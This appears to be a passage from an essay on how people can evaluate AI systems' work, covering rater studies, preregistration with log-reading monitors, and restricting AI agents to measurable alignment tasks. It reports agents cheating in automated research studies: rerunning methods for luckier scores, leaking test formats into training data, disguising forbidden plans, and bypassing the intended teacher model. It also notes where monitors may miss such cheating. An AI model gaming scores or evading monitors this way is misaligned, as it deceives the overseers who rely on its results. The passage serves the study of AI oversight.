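Evaluators may be helped most by seeing the evidence an AI system found without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of their AI fact-checker's output for the sentences it was unsure about. Seeing its verdicts, explanations and confidence scores made raters rely on it too much. Seeing only search results and quotations made them more accurate when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Combining these raters' judgments with the fact-checker's verdicts on the remaining sentences raised overall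 accuracy to 91.3%. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the verdicts and explanations became harmful. An evaluator who has to judge many similar allegations may therefore learn more from practice than from the AI system's explanations.

### Ruling the flaw out in advance

An evaluator who sets the terms of the work can sometimes prevent the flaw. A rule that would cut the chance of the payroll flaw from 30% to 10% is worth up to £20,000 to a company that would otherwise ignore the critic.

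One such rule is to require a simpler design. A bank could insist on a loan model that adds up points from a one-page table, instead of a neural network. Its staff can then read the whole table, so they would see any secret condition that approves certain applications. The bank may have to accept less accurate predictions, and the table can still be unfair or rest on biased data.

Evaluators can also require preregistration and complete logs, which helped an AI detector to recognise flawed research in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, combined the two. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The procedure was:

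1. An agent writes a short paper about its method, without results, and the system freezes the text.
2. A monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way.
3. The agent trains the model.
4. A separate program scores the model on test examples that the agent never sees.
5. After the run, another monitor reads the agents' full logs for signs of cheating.

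Agents had to register a plan before they could get an official score for it, which made it harder to try out many plans in private. The final check still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Preregistration doesn't prevent such reruns, but they are visible in the logs. Other agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the cheating methods became the reported result for any kind of misbehaviour.

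These checks might miss other cheating. The agents and the monitors used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. The rules also allowed some damage they were supposed to prevent. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but the tests were too small to detect moderate losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten passed. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it's probably not chance that all ten scores fell.

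### Working only on what can be measured

A more drastic precaution is to give AI systems only work whose success is easy to measure. How much this leaves out depends on the field. Carlsmith considers alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- **"Number go up":** a clear measurement improves, such as a model's error in predicting text.
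- **Normal science:** people judge whether an experiment was informative and whether a theory fits the data. They disagree, but new experiments and mathematics keep correcting them.
- **Conceptual research:** people can only think and argue about it, as in much of philosophy and in forecasts of the distant future.

Whether work is conceptual in this sense depends on how it can be checked, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because astronomers could test its predictions. Carlsmith's examples from alignment research include identifying new kinds of danger and planning an overall safety strategy. People have a poor record of settling such questions, though philosophers often agree about which work is good. Carlsmith is therefore most worried about evaluating conceptual research, and suggests automating experimental research first and using it to build better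 ways of checking the rest.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) responds to the same difficulty by choosing a problem with a single objective score, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score is 0 if the stronger model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

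The best method also worked on mathematics problems (0.94) and less well on code (0.47). It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its own commercial models. Agents also found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, which would have been harder without a clear definition of the task.

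Chen and colleagues also chose measurable problems, partly so that they could test each method on a benchmark and an agent couldn't succeed by persuading a fallible person. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents' best methods beat those ideas on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and report the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

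One objection is that this leaves the most important work undone. Researchers can't safely test whether an advanced AI system misbehaves by putting it where it could do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about real danger. No score measures how good that judgment is. Anthropic accepts that most alignment problems are less neat than the one it chose, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare kinds of misbehaviour, for which no benchmark exists, among the gaps in their approach.

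Defenders reply that measurable work can make work that can't be measured easier to check. Anthropic argues that if agents find better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one, developers could use those methods to train AI systems that evaluate vaguer tasks. Carlsmith asks how much untestable conceptual research it took to learn to build rockets and nuclear reactors. He is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems that do alignment research as well as top human experts doesn't require major untestable advances. But he expects that building a safe system far more capable than people will require some.

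The reply is a good reason to start with measurable tasks but a weaker reason to expect success on the others, because it assumes that methods proven where people can check the answers will also work where they can't. An evaluator makes the same assumption when applying an audited hit rate to flaws that nobody can demonstrate reproducibly. The comparison with rockets is also limited, since engineers could watch test rockets explode and try again. Carlsmith acknowledges that a mistake in a safety assessment may not allow a second attempt.

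Researchers can test part of this assumption. Carlsmith proposes planting subtle errors in philosophical arguments, finding people who can't detect them unaided, and measuring whether debate or other AI assistance helps. Because the researchers planted the errors, they would know the right answers even in a field where people usually disagree about them. The results would still depend on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.
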